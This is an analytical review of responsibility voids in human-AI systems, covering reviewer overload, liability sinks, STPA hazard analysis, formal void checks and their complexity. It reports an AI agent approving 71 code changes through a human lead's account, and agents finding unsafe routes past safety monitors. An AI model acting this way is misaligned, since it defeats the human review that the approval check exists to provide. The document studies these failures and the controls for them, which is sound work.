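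Romanchuk and Bondar describe the threshold as a "phase transition" beyond which verification stops working altogether, as in the third column. In the last column, the reviewer still understands 20 changes however many arrive, so the vacuum grows gradually. If the reviewer approves the rest unread, the vacuum covers 20 of 40 changes, or 140 of 160. How suddenly responsibility disappears therefore depends on how reviewers spend their time.

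Their argument is conceptual. They report no measurements, call their examples schematic, and write that the vacuum "does not require empirical validation". This is reasonable for the basic point, since it follows from arithmetic that people who must approve changes faster than they can understand them will approve some they do not understand. But we cannot learn from arithmetic how many workplaces require approvals at that pace or what reviewers do there.

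Romanchuk and Bondar describe three ways to address the responsibility vacuum. A company can limit the number of changes, make someone responsible for whole batches, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. They acknowledge that the third option leaves the vacuum in place for individual decisions. The person responsible for a batch would not have to understand every change, but would still need feedback, such as error rates after release and the results of reading a sample of the changes.

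### What has happened to human review

The most detailed measurements come from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. By the end of the study, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to handle.

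| Share of changes with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout the study, the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like the last column of the worked example than a sudden collapse. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number with written human comments still rose by about two-thirds, but the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, since a reviewer may study a change closely and have nothing to add.

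Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared the first quarter of 2024 with three quarters up to June 2026, using public code from 224 organisations. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use and to 46% on the others. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of declining attention. However, the median regular contributor also submitted 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35%. The decline could therefore mean that reviewers were working as hard as before but could not keep up.

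In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality. If the agents had improved, it would have been reasonable to approve more of their work.

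Some evidence also suggests that reviewers take more trouble over AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes. So AI-written code does not always get a lighter review, and the evidence for pressure from volume is stronger.

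### What approval records leave out

None of these studies measured capacity directly, and approval records are a poor substitute. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes by AI agents in popular open-source projects and found no recorded human review for about 84% of them, but some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

Conversely, a change may have a recorded approval even though nobody has read the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports on a London financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead. Over two weeks in October 2026, developers and their agents merged 263 changes into the main version of the product. Each change had passed its required check and had an approval from an account other than its author's. For 71 of them, an AI agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. Manji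 had made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which.

One engineer at the startup approved two changes on the condition that a related fault was fixed first. The platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. The engineer had understood and reported the problem, but the merging process checked only for approval.

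Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research would explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they failed, the organisation would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show that they understood it.

### Do more automated checks make matters worse?

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks widens the gap between authority and understanding. Reading a "passed" message is much quicker than reading code, so a busy reviewer who receives more such messages will read less code. With less practice, the reviewer may also become less able to understand it. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the checks catch errors, but their claim is about who understands the decision, so it could be true even if the software improved.

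*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that the checks missed, or code that visibly failed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often overlooked the defects that the checks missed, while feeling highly confident. The experiment varied the agent's output and not the number of checks, so it does not show that adding checks makes people less careful.

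Better checks can also leave fewer defects for people to miss. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 defects planted in scientific software. Automated checks stopped 18 of them, and an AI reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47. Choosing the AI reviewer involved a trade-off between catching defects and avoiding false rejections. The models tested caught 31 to 46 of those 47 defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of 69 changes without planted defects. Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones.

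Automation can also raise H. If checks handled routine errors and cut the necessary reading time in the worked example from 24 minutes to 16, the reviewer could understand 30 changes a week instead of 20. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and interviewees credited AI with clearing away smaller problems. But developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

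At He and colleagues' company, automated review replaced some human review, as Romanchuk and Bondar would expect. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures miss many faults, especially slow damage to the code's maintainability, but they show no sudden drop in quality. The claim that checks displace human reading is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies varied the number of checks while keeping the workload constant. The evidence gives no reason to remove checks, but it suggests that a company should not count a reviewer's approval as independent confirmation when the reviewer saw only the checks' results.

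### The liability sink

A person who approves something without being able to judge it may still take the blame if it goes wrong. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares this person to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea to analyse how safety-critical AI systems distribute tasks and blame.

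In one of their cases, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it lost the record of her path, so it could not predict where she was going and warn the safety driver in time. Uber had deactivated the automated braking system and did little to check that its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the family out of court. The safety driver, who had been distracted, pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault herself, so this is not a pure liability sink, but Uber's decisions had left her with more of the risk.

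Ryan and colleagues' other case is a tool they are developing to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of complications, such as a heart attack, within six months. The doctor may ignore its prediction. Gaps in the training data could make the tool unreliable for some groups of patients, and many of the proposed safeguards rely on the doctor to notice this. This adds work to the consultation, and the doctor could end up carrying more risk than without the tool.

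Lawton and colleagues argue that a patient in England would probably sue the doctor rather than the developer. To win against the developer, the patient would have to prove a specific defect in an opaque program, and the product liability law of 1987 appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the employer can pay the damages. This argument rests on legal reasoning, and they cite no cases of doctors who lost such claims. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a similar concern that, under the European Union's AI Act, human overseers could become a "liability sponge" for failures they cannot realistically prevent.

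One remedy is to change what the doctor sees. For example, the program could predict the results of each treatment for the doctor and patient to discuss, instead of recommending insulin. Lawton and colleagues think doctors would be more willing to accept liability for a decision they had understood and made themselves.

### Why a veto is not enough

A void check that tests only for veto power would pass the system that Lawton and colleagues criticise, just as it passed the software release with three vetoes. If the program recommends a harmful treatment and the doctor accepts it, the doctor is counterfactually responsible because they could have rejected it. The program is also responsible, since it could have recommended something else, but it cannot be accountable. The developer is not counterfactually responsible, because better training data might have made the error less likely but would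 not have guaranteed a safe recommendation for this patient. The doctor is therefore the only person the check identifies, even when the model includes the developer.

The stricter check from that example also covers good recommendations and what the doctor can know. Under this check, a doctor who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones is no longer responsible for the harm. This leaves a responsibility void unless someone else could have recognised the error.

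Even this stricter check can miss a shortage of time, as with the reviewer who can read only 20 of the week's 40 changes. If reading a change always reveals whether it is faulty, each change passes when an engineer checks it alone, because the reviewer could have chosen to read that one. To catch the shortage, the engineer has to model the whole week, including the limit of 20 readings. Unless the reviewer can tell in advance which changes are safe to skip, no choice of 20 guarantees the right decision on all 40. If there are 20 changes or fewer, the reviewer can read them all, and the check on the whole week also passes.

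## Can a hazard analysis be turned into a check a computer can run?

A hazard analysis can be partly turned into a check a computer can run. Researchers have turned STPA's results into formal rules that a program can check, and checks for responsibility voids are formal from the start. But someone first has to describe the system more exactly than a control-structure diagram does, and any mistake in that description carries over into the result.

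### What a diagram leaves open

The diagram for the two purchasing agents with $12,000 orders has an arrow labelled "place an order" from each agent to the ordering system, and another that carries A's orders to agent B. This is enough for an STPA review. Before a program can search for voids, an engineer has to settle five things that the diagram leaves vague or omits:

| What the program needs | In the diagram | In a formal model |
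|---|---|---|
| States | A box for the ordering system | The day's total: $0, $12,000 or $24,000 |
| Allowed actions | "Place an order" | Each agent places one $12,000 order or holds back |
| Order | Nothing | A chooses, then B |
| Who observes what | An arrow carrying A's orders to B | B knows A's choice before making its own |
| Forbidden outcome | "The day's orders exceed the cap" | The total is above $10,000 once both have chosen |

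Settling these details raises questions that nobody had to answer while drawing the diagram. Does an order count towards the total if the supplier later rejects it? Can an agent split a purchase into two orders?

The engineer can leave the agents' decision rules out of the model because a void check goes through every action each agent could take instead of predicting which one it will take. This helps with agents built on language models, since nobody can write down their decision logic as a short set of rules.

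### Rules for a train door

Attempts to formalise STPA go back more than a decade. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) breaks each unsafe control action into four parts: the controller, whether it gives or withholds a command, the command, and the context. An example is "The train door controller gives the open-door command while the train is moving."

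Engineers describe the context with a few variables. For the train door, these are whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, whether there is an emergency, and whether someone is in the doorway. Four variables with two values each give 16 contexts, and the controller can give or withhold the command in each, so a program can list 32 candidates. Engineers then cross out the ones that are not hazardous. The program usually cannot make this selection, because a complete model of the train's behaviour rarely exists early in a project.

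Crossing out is easier than coming up with hazards from scratch, but it works only if the variables and their values are complete. Thomas warns that an analyst might list a door's positions as "open" and "closed" and forget that it can be partly open.

The remaining entries determine what the controller must do. For one command, let P(c) mean that giving it in context c leads to a hazard, N(c) that withholding it does, and R(c) that the controller is required to give it. Then:

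P(c) ⇒ ¬R(c)

N(c) ⇒ R(c)

If P(c) and N(c) are both true, no rule can satisfy both lines, and the controller has no safe choice in that context. In one of Thomas's examples, from a nuclear power plant, a ruptured steam generator tube is normally a reason to close a steam valve, but closing it while other support systems are inadequate could overheat the reactor. Thomas assumed that keeping the valve open might then be best, and asked for experts to review that assumption. A program can detect such conflicts, but resolving them usually requires changing the design.

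This test for conflicts is close to a void check. Suppose agent A has placed its $12,000 order. The total then exceeds the cap whether or not B orders, so P and N are both true for B, and B has no safe choice. The same is true of A from the start if we count an action as hazardous whenever a later agent's choice could still lead to a hazard. With this definition, the test finds a conflict exactly when no action guarantees the constraint under the formula for counterfactual responsibility. A void is then a harmful outcome in which every agent faced such a conflict at its turn. Thomas's procedure checks one controller at a time and does not combine the results this way, but an engineer could.

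Thomas, who invented the method, reports that it uncovered safety requirements for spacecraft and air transport that nobody had considered during normal development. This account is not a controlled comparison.

Asim Abdulkhaleq, at the University of Stuttgart, later translated STPA's results into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at every moment or eventually. The rule that a train's doors must not be open while it is moving becomes □(moving → ¬open), where □ means "always". A program called a model checker can then search the states that a model of the software can reach for a sequence of events that breaks the rule. This formula describes what the door controller does, but a void check also needs the "there is an action" part of the responsibility formula, which describes what somebody could have done instead.

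### Software that looks for missing duties

*Formalised Responsibility Modelling for Automated Socio-Technical Systems Analysis* (Simpson, 2017) starts from duties instead of commands. Users of Simpson's software, RESME, draw a model of the people and organisations in a system, the duties they hold, and the resources each duty requires or produces. The software can check the model for six of the eight faults on Sommerville's list. It leaves out duplicated and uncommunicated duties, which are hard to see in such a model.

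Simpson tested it on the 2006 emergency plan for the Hunterston nuclear site in Scotland:

| Analysis | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unassignment | Duties with no holder, resources with no source | Nobody had to dispose of contaminated clothing or provide showers and clean clothes |
| Criticality | The party on which most duties depend | The site emergency controller, who alone could declare an off-site emergency |
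| Overload | Parties with more than a set number of duties | Five parties, led by the police with nine |
| Reliance | Parties that need others to fulfil their own duties | All the main parties depended heavily on others |
| Discharge | Duties that fail when someone is unavailable | If the site operator is out of contact, its central support centre is not set up |

Because of the missing duties, evacuees with contaminated clothes might reach a rest centre after an accident and find that no organisation had prepared for them. A void check would not find this fault, since several organisations could have provided showers. RESME could also miss it, because it can report that a duty has no holder only if somebody has entered the duty in the model.

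Simpson compared the results with the 2015 version of the plan and with other researchers' notes on two emergency exercises. The newer plan had fixed some of the problems, but the site controller was still the only person who could declare an off-site emergency. The exercises did not test the rest centres, so they provide no evidence about the missing duties. The most serious problem in the exercises was communication. In one, agencies in the same control room passed messages on carbon paper because they could not exchange them electronically. The model did not show this problem because the plan did not say which channels the agencies would use.

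A second case study, of the TCAS collision-avoidance system, shows how much the results depend on the modeller's choices. The software flagged the TCAS unit as overloaded, but only because Simpson had divided its work into many small duties. Nobody in the first model was accountable for a badly designed unit until Simpson added the manufacturer. Simpson acknowledges that the initial automated analysis added little to what was already in the source documents. The rest of the evaluation consisted only of interviews with one air traffic controller and one pilot, and a study of seven people building models.

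### A calendar agent and two requirements

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to one small AI agent and carries the analysis through to a computer search. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

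Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by asking what each stakeholder values and treating the opposite as a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting value timely news, so a late notice is a loss for them. After working out how the agent could cause these losses, they write two requirements:

- Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises it.
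- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies everyone else attending.

A program cannot test words such as "essential" and "promptly", so the next step replaces them with specifications about data and tool calls:

| Requirement | Specification | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Protect private information | Event details, and anything derived from them, are private to non-attendees; no email may contain data that is private to its recipient | Data flow |
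| Notify attendees | One email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event | Sequence of tool calls |

A separate program would intercept each tool call and enforce these rules, so that safety would not depend on the agent following instructions. It would block some calls, require others, let safe ones through, and ask the user about doubtful ones. It would need labels showing which data are confidential, which sources are trustworthy and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose adding these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

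They then modelled the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language with an analyser that tries every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants without leaking anything.

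This shows that the design can work, within limits. The search would miss a violation that takes more steps than the chosen length. The result also depends on correct labels, because an event title wrongly marked as public would pass. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a running agent.

Rules that are safe individually can also make the agent useless when combined. One cautious policy they suggest blocks all emails once the agent has listed the user's events, but the second specification requires an email after every change. An agent that lists the events to find a clash then can't move any of them, because it would have to send an email that the policy blocks. Thomas's test for conflicts would detect this if engineers treated a missing notice as a hazard.

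The Alloy search covers unsafe data flows and tool sequences, but not responsibility. To check for a void, an engineer would have to add the choices open to the user and the agent. Suppose the user first decides whether to move the meeting, and the agent then writes the email. The constraint is that the agent resolves the clash without a leak. The user cannot guarantee this, since refusing leaves the clash in place and agreeing leaves the email to the agent. If the email reveals the appointment, the agent alone is counterfactually responsible because it could have left the appointment out, so there is no void.

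### From sentences to formulas

Doshi and colleagues translated two requirements for an agent with three tools. A company with hundreds of policies would want to automate the translation, and language models are an obvious candidate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Such errors are dangerous because a formula with the wrong meaning can still be valid. A program could then prove that the agent obeys the formula even though the agent breaks the rule people meant.

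Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the main bottleneck, but the later stages have problems too. In one study, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. No approach in the survey was logically reliable, able to handle large systems and faithful to the meaning of the requirements without making the agent less useful. However, Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

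A newer system, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), does considerably better. A language model drafts the specifications, and the researchers check them by hand against each clause of the policy. The agent has to write a plan before it uses any tool, and a program verifies the plan against the specifications. In one example, an airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. The agent's plan looks up the reservation and checks how long ago the passenger booked, but omits the check for flights already taken. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent has accessed the reservation. A monitor also checks each tool call while the agent works, in case the agent departs from the plan.

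On 207 tasks with four language models, SOTERIA's agents never broke a specification, while the other methods reached at most 93% compliance. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor blocks any call that would break a specification, and the same specifications define compliance. A mistake in the specifications would not lower the score. The agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative, which is more informative because it suggests that strict enforcement need not severely limit what an agent can do. As in the calendar study, the specifications cover tool use but not who could have prevented a violation.

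### How the work grows with the system

Even with a correct model, a void check may take too long. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov measure its difficulty by the pattern of "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃) in the question. A system has no voids if the following is true, where the large ∨ means "for at least one agent i":

∀v₁ … ∀vₙ ( γ ∨ ⋁ᵢ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ )

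A system is free of voids if, for all combinations of actions, either the constraint holds or there is an agent that had an action that would have guaranteed it for all later actions. The pattern "for all, there is, for all" has three blocks, and computer scientists call the class of such questions Π₃. Checking that a system is free of voids is Π₃-complete, which means it belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it.

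| Question about every harmful outcome | Name | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is at least one agent responsible? | Void-free | Π₃-complete |
| Is at most one agent responsible? | Diffusion-free | Π₂-complete |
| Is exactly one agent responsible? | Both | Π₂-complete |
| Is at least one agent responsible at order d or lower? | Void-free at order d | Π₂d₊₁-complete |

The subscript in the last row, 2d + 1, comes from Jiang and Naumov's paper on higher-order responsibility. Each further order adds two blocks, so including second-order responsibility gives Π₅ and including third-order responsibility gives Π₇. The third row surprised Jiang and Naumov, because one would expect a combined question to be at least as hard as its harder part. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can answer any of these questions quickly in every case.

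These results apply to compact models, in which the engineer writes the constraint as a formula such as ¬(a ∨ b). The engineer could instead draw every possible course of events as a tree. Shi shows that the time for a check is then proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by the length of the formula being checked. That is polynomial time, which usually counts as fast. But the tree itself grows exponentially, because it needs a separate endpoint for every combination of actions. If each agent acts once and has four possible actions, n agents give 4ⁿ combinations:

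| Agents | Combinations | Time at a billion combinations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,096 | 4 millionths of a second |
| 12 | about 16.8 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 30 | about 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 40 | about 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

The void check can be hard even with few agents. Jiang and Naumov's proof of this uses only three, each of which sets many yes-or-no variables at once. An AI agent that can send any email has far more than four actions, so an engineer would have to group them, for instance by whether the email contains private data.

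Conversely, a system with many agents can be easy to check if the problem has a simple structure. Suppose forty purchasing agents share one spending cap. They act in turn, and each can spend $0, $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000. There are about 10²⁴ combinations of orders, but only the running total affects what the remaining agents can do. After k agents have acted, there are 3k + 1 possible totals. Adding these up from k = 0 to k = 40 gives 2,501 cases to check.

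The answer is also simple in this example, because overspending is a void exactly when the first 39 agents have already broken the cap. If they haven't, the last agent can keep spending within the cap by ordering nothing, so it is responsible for any overspending. If they have, the last agent can't prevent the overspending, and no earlier agent could have guaranteed the cap, because all the agents after it might have ordered the maximum. The complexity results therefore rule out a method that is fast for every system, but a particular system can still have a fast check.

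Real agents also do things that these models omit, such as retrying a failed step or acting partly at random. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) represents decisions as a network that can contain loops, so agents can return to an earlier point. For systems with probabilities, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* introduces a logic whose formulas a program can check in polynomial memory, although the time may still grow exponentially. Shi leaves for future work games in which agents cannot see all earlier moves.

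Repairing a system can also be difficult. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) studies how to find a minimal set of rules that leaves no responsibility gap, so that removing anything from the set would open one. It relates this problem to vertex cover, a classic hard problem of choosing points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them.

### What happens when the model is wrong

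Leveson and Thomas say in their handbook that mistakes about who controls whom seldom change STPA's results. Void checks are more sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose an engineer modeling the clean-up job that needs two votes to halt wrongly believes that the human operator can overrule the monitoring agent. The model then has no void, because the operator can always stop the job. In reality the two votes count equally, and there is a void whenever the monitor abstains.

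In an STPA diagram, the same mistake would put the operator above the monitor instead of beside it. The analyst would still list the monitor's failure to vote as an unsafe control action, because STPA requires this even when a safeguard exists. When looking for loss scenarios, the analyst would also ask why the operator's command might have no effect, and might discover that the operator cannot overrule anyone. A program running a void check does not test the operator's power, because that power is part of its input.

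Leaving out an action can be just as misleading. A budget program that acts last and can refuse the day's orders removes the void from the purchasing example. But suppose agent B can also pay $12,000 with a company card, which the program does not control. If A places an order and B uses the card, the company overspends and nobody is counterfactually responsible:

- A could not have guaranteed the cap by holding back, because B might still have used the card.
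- B could not have guaranteed it by leaving the card alone, because the program might have allowed A's order.
- The program could not have cancelled the card payment.

The check therefore misses a void because one payment method, the card, was left out. An STPA analyst could also overlook the card, but would still have useful findings about the rest of the system. The void check gives only one result for the whole system, so the omission makes that result wrong.

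If engineers are unsure about the order in which agents act or what each can see of earlier actions, they can guard against getting this wrong by modelling all the agents as acting at once. An action that prevents the harm whatever the other agents do will still prevent it if some of them have already acted, so a system with no void in this model has none in any order. The model does produce some false alarms. For example, the dance team that must match colours has a void when all three dancers choose at once, but none when they choose in turn, whatever the order.

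No equally simple precaution exists for mistakes about what agents can do. Giving an agent more actions never reduces its own ability to prevent a harm, but it can reduce the other agents' ability to guarantee that the harm won't happen. An engineer who is unsure whether B has a company card should therefore run the check both with and without the card. With ten such doubts, changing one assumption at a time takes ten extra runs, while covering every combination takes 1,024 runs in total. If the verdict changes, the engineer knows which facts to confirm before relying on it.

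## How well does STPA work, and what does it cost?

Analysts using STPA tend to find hazards that older methods miss, particularly those involving software and people. But much of the evidence comes from small studies or from people who developed or promote the method, and different analysts often reach different results. Google reports that its analyses have taken from a few days to several weeks of engineers' time.

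### Comparisons with older methods

The usual alternatives to STPA are fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). To build a fault tree, analysts start from a known hazard, such as a train door opening between stations, and work backwards to the events that could cause it. They join the events with "and" and "or", then look for the smallest combinations that would cause the hazard. In FMEA, they start from each component, list the ways it could fail, trace the effects, and score each failure by its severity, its likelihood and the chance of detecting it.

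Leveson and colleagues used aircraft wheel brakes to compare STPA with the safety assessment process in the aerospace standard ARP 4761, which includes both older methods. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that the STPA results included hazards missing from the ARP 4761 results, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson invented STPA, so the comparison is not independent, and researchers can easily put more skill or effort into their own method.

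Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a fairer test with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. The students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software of a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and the TCAS collision-avoidance system. They worked on paper so that the quality of software tools would not affect the results. With STPA they identified more software safety requirements but took longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

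Neither researcher invented STPA, although Abdulkhaleq developed ways of automating parts of it. A more serious limitation is that the experiment counted different requirements without weighing their importance. It also covered only software, where fault trees and FMEA are weakest, so it does not show that STPA is better at finding mechanical faults such as a sticking valve.

Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, obtained a less favourable result with people from the industry. They held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine participants, on driverless haul trucks, automated underground mining and remotely operated processing plants. Participants tried four methods for about 75 minutes each:

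| Method | What it was best for |
|---|---|
| HAZID, a traditional hazard identification exercise | Identifying threats across a broad scope; easy to use |
| FMECA, a version of FMEA | Detailed study of equipment failures |
| STPA | Finding holes in the design of control systems |
| SAfER, which examines the strategies people use to make decisions | Judging the size of impacts and suggesting follow-up actions; most effective overall |

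Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and proposed combining parts of several. STPA came last on the agenda, so participants may have been tired by then, or may have benefited from studying the same system all day. They had 75 minutes to be introduced to STPA and try it for the first time, which is a hard test for a method that begins with drawing a control structure.

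Other comparisons mostly favour STPA but often end with the same advice, to use it alongside other methods. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies of autonomous ships that found STPA best at covering the most important hazards. It also cites a study of mobile robots in which STPA did better than bow-tie analysis, a method that maps the causes and consequences of a single event, though the researchers still recommended using both. Overall, the comparisons support adding STPA to older methods more than replacing them.

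### Do different analysts get the same results?

A method that finds many hazards is less useful if the list depends mainly on who is using it. Researchers therefore test whether analysts agree with one another, whether they repeat their own results later, and whether they match a benchmark, usually an expert's analysis. Several of these tests summarise the match with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

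MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of real risks the analyst identified and FN the number missed. FP is the number of false alarms and TN the number of non-risks correctly left out. A perfect match gives a score of 1, and guessing gives about 0.

Suppose experts consider 40 of 100 possible risks real, and an analyst identifies 30 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60. The coefficient is (30 × 50 − 10 × 10) / 2,400, or about 0.58. To reach roughly 0.8, the analyst would have to identify 35 of the 40 and only five of the other 60.

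*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with three other methods on an imaginary workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest coefficient. However, each of the four analysts used only one method, so the one who used STPA may have been the best analyst.

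In another test, practitioners applied STPA and two other methods on two occasions. They identified the most risks with STPA, but their consistency and accuracy were weak to moderate with all three methods, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

There is more evidence about CAST, an accident investigation method also based on STAMP. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 practitioners analysed Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe using CAST and two other methods, AcciMap and AcciNet, and repeated the work four weeks later. Consistency was again weak to moderate. Agreement between analysts, measured for ten participants, was significantly higher with CAST than with the other methods.

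That result probably overstates how well STPA analysts would agree. The researchers gave participants a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributory factors to assign to it. STPA analysts have to draw their own control structure and think of the causes, so they have more chances to disagree. Participants using AcciMap had 37 factors to place, which may have made agreement harder for them.

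An earlier comparison by Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson, based on four independent analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea, left more of the work to the analysts. According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, when different analysts used the same method, the causal factors they identified overlapped by 65% for CAST and 38% for AcciMap. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%, so the choice of method seems to have mattered more than the choice of analyst.

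Accuracy was no better than consistency. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared practitioners' results with experts' results for CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet. The correlations were weak to moderate, below the level of about 0.8 that the researchers considered acceptable.

One possible remedy is to combine several people's analyses. Dallat and Salmon studied a related method, Net-HARMS, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly, but the pooled results were significantly more accurate. Experts also thought some of the apparent false alarms might be credible risks, so the benchmark may have been incomplete.

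*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns against relying on pooling, because combining inconsistent analyses adds false alarms as well as real findings. The warning matters most after an accident, when an organisation has to decide which of many possible causes to act on. Pooling is easier to justify before deployment, because a false alarm usually wastes some engineering time, while a missed hazard may lead to a loss.

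None of these tests compared an analysis with accidents that happened later. That comparison would require analysts to study systems before launch and someone to record which later incidents appeared in their results. Google's account of its 2021 quota outage does not show that an analysis predicted it, because the account leaves unclear whether engineers had written the matching scenario beforehand.

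### What Google spent and found

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) dates Google's first use of STPA to 2020. Its main example is a program for Google Maps that existed only as a design when engineers analysed it. An outside supplier sends a file listing all current road closures. The program compares each new file with the previous one, then adds or removes closures on the map.

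Suppose the second file lists a new closure for a parade, but the program's attempt to add it to the map fails. The third file lists the same closure, so the program finds no difference between the two files and never tries again. Google Maps keeps directing drivers into the parade. The program's process model is wrong because it treats the previous file as a record of what is on the map. Comparing each new file with the map would avoid the problem.

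In the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein says that the developers found about three design flaws in the first session, which lasted 90 minutes, and then asked for more sessions. In the end, five engineers spent about 27 hours in total and found seven flaws, or a little under four hours per flaw. This includes fixing the flaws, which was quick because the engineers only had to rewrite a design document.

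The conference slides give the figure as 26 hours, compared with months of work if the flaws had been found later. The months are a rough estimate. Ordinary testing might have caught some of the flaws early, and nobody designed the program again without STPA to check.

Google reports spending "engineer-weeks" on each analysis of some of its most complex systems and finding hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts. Engineers addressed some with quick fixes and others with longer projects. Google does not say how many of the scenarios were serious or how many of the scenarios other reviews would have found.

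Some scenarios concern duties instead of code. In one of Klein and colleagues' examples, an engineer does not roll back a faulty release because two teams share responsibility for alerts and each expects the other to respond. A void check would find that either team could have acted, so it would report diffusion. The STPA scenario adds the likely reason neither did.

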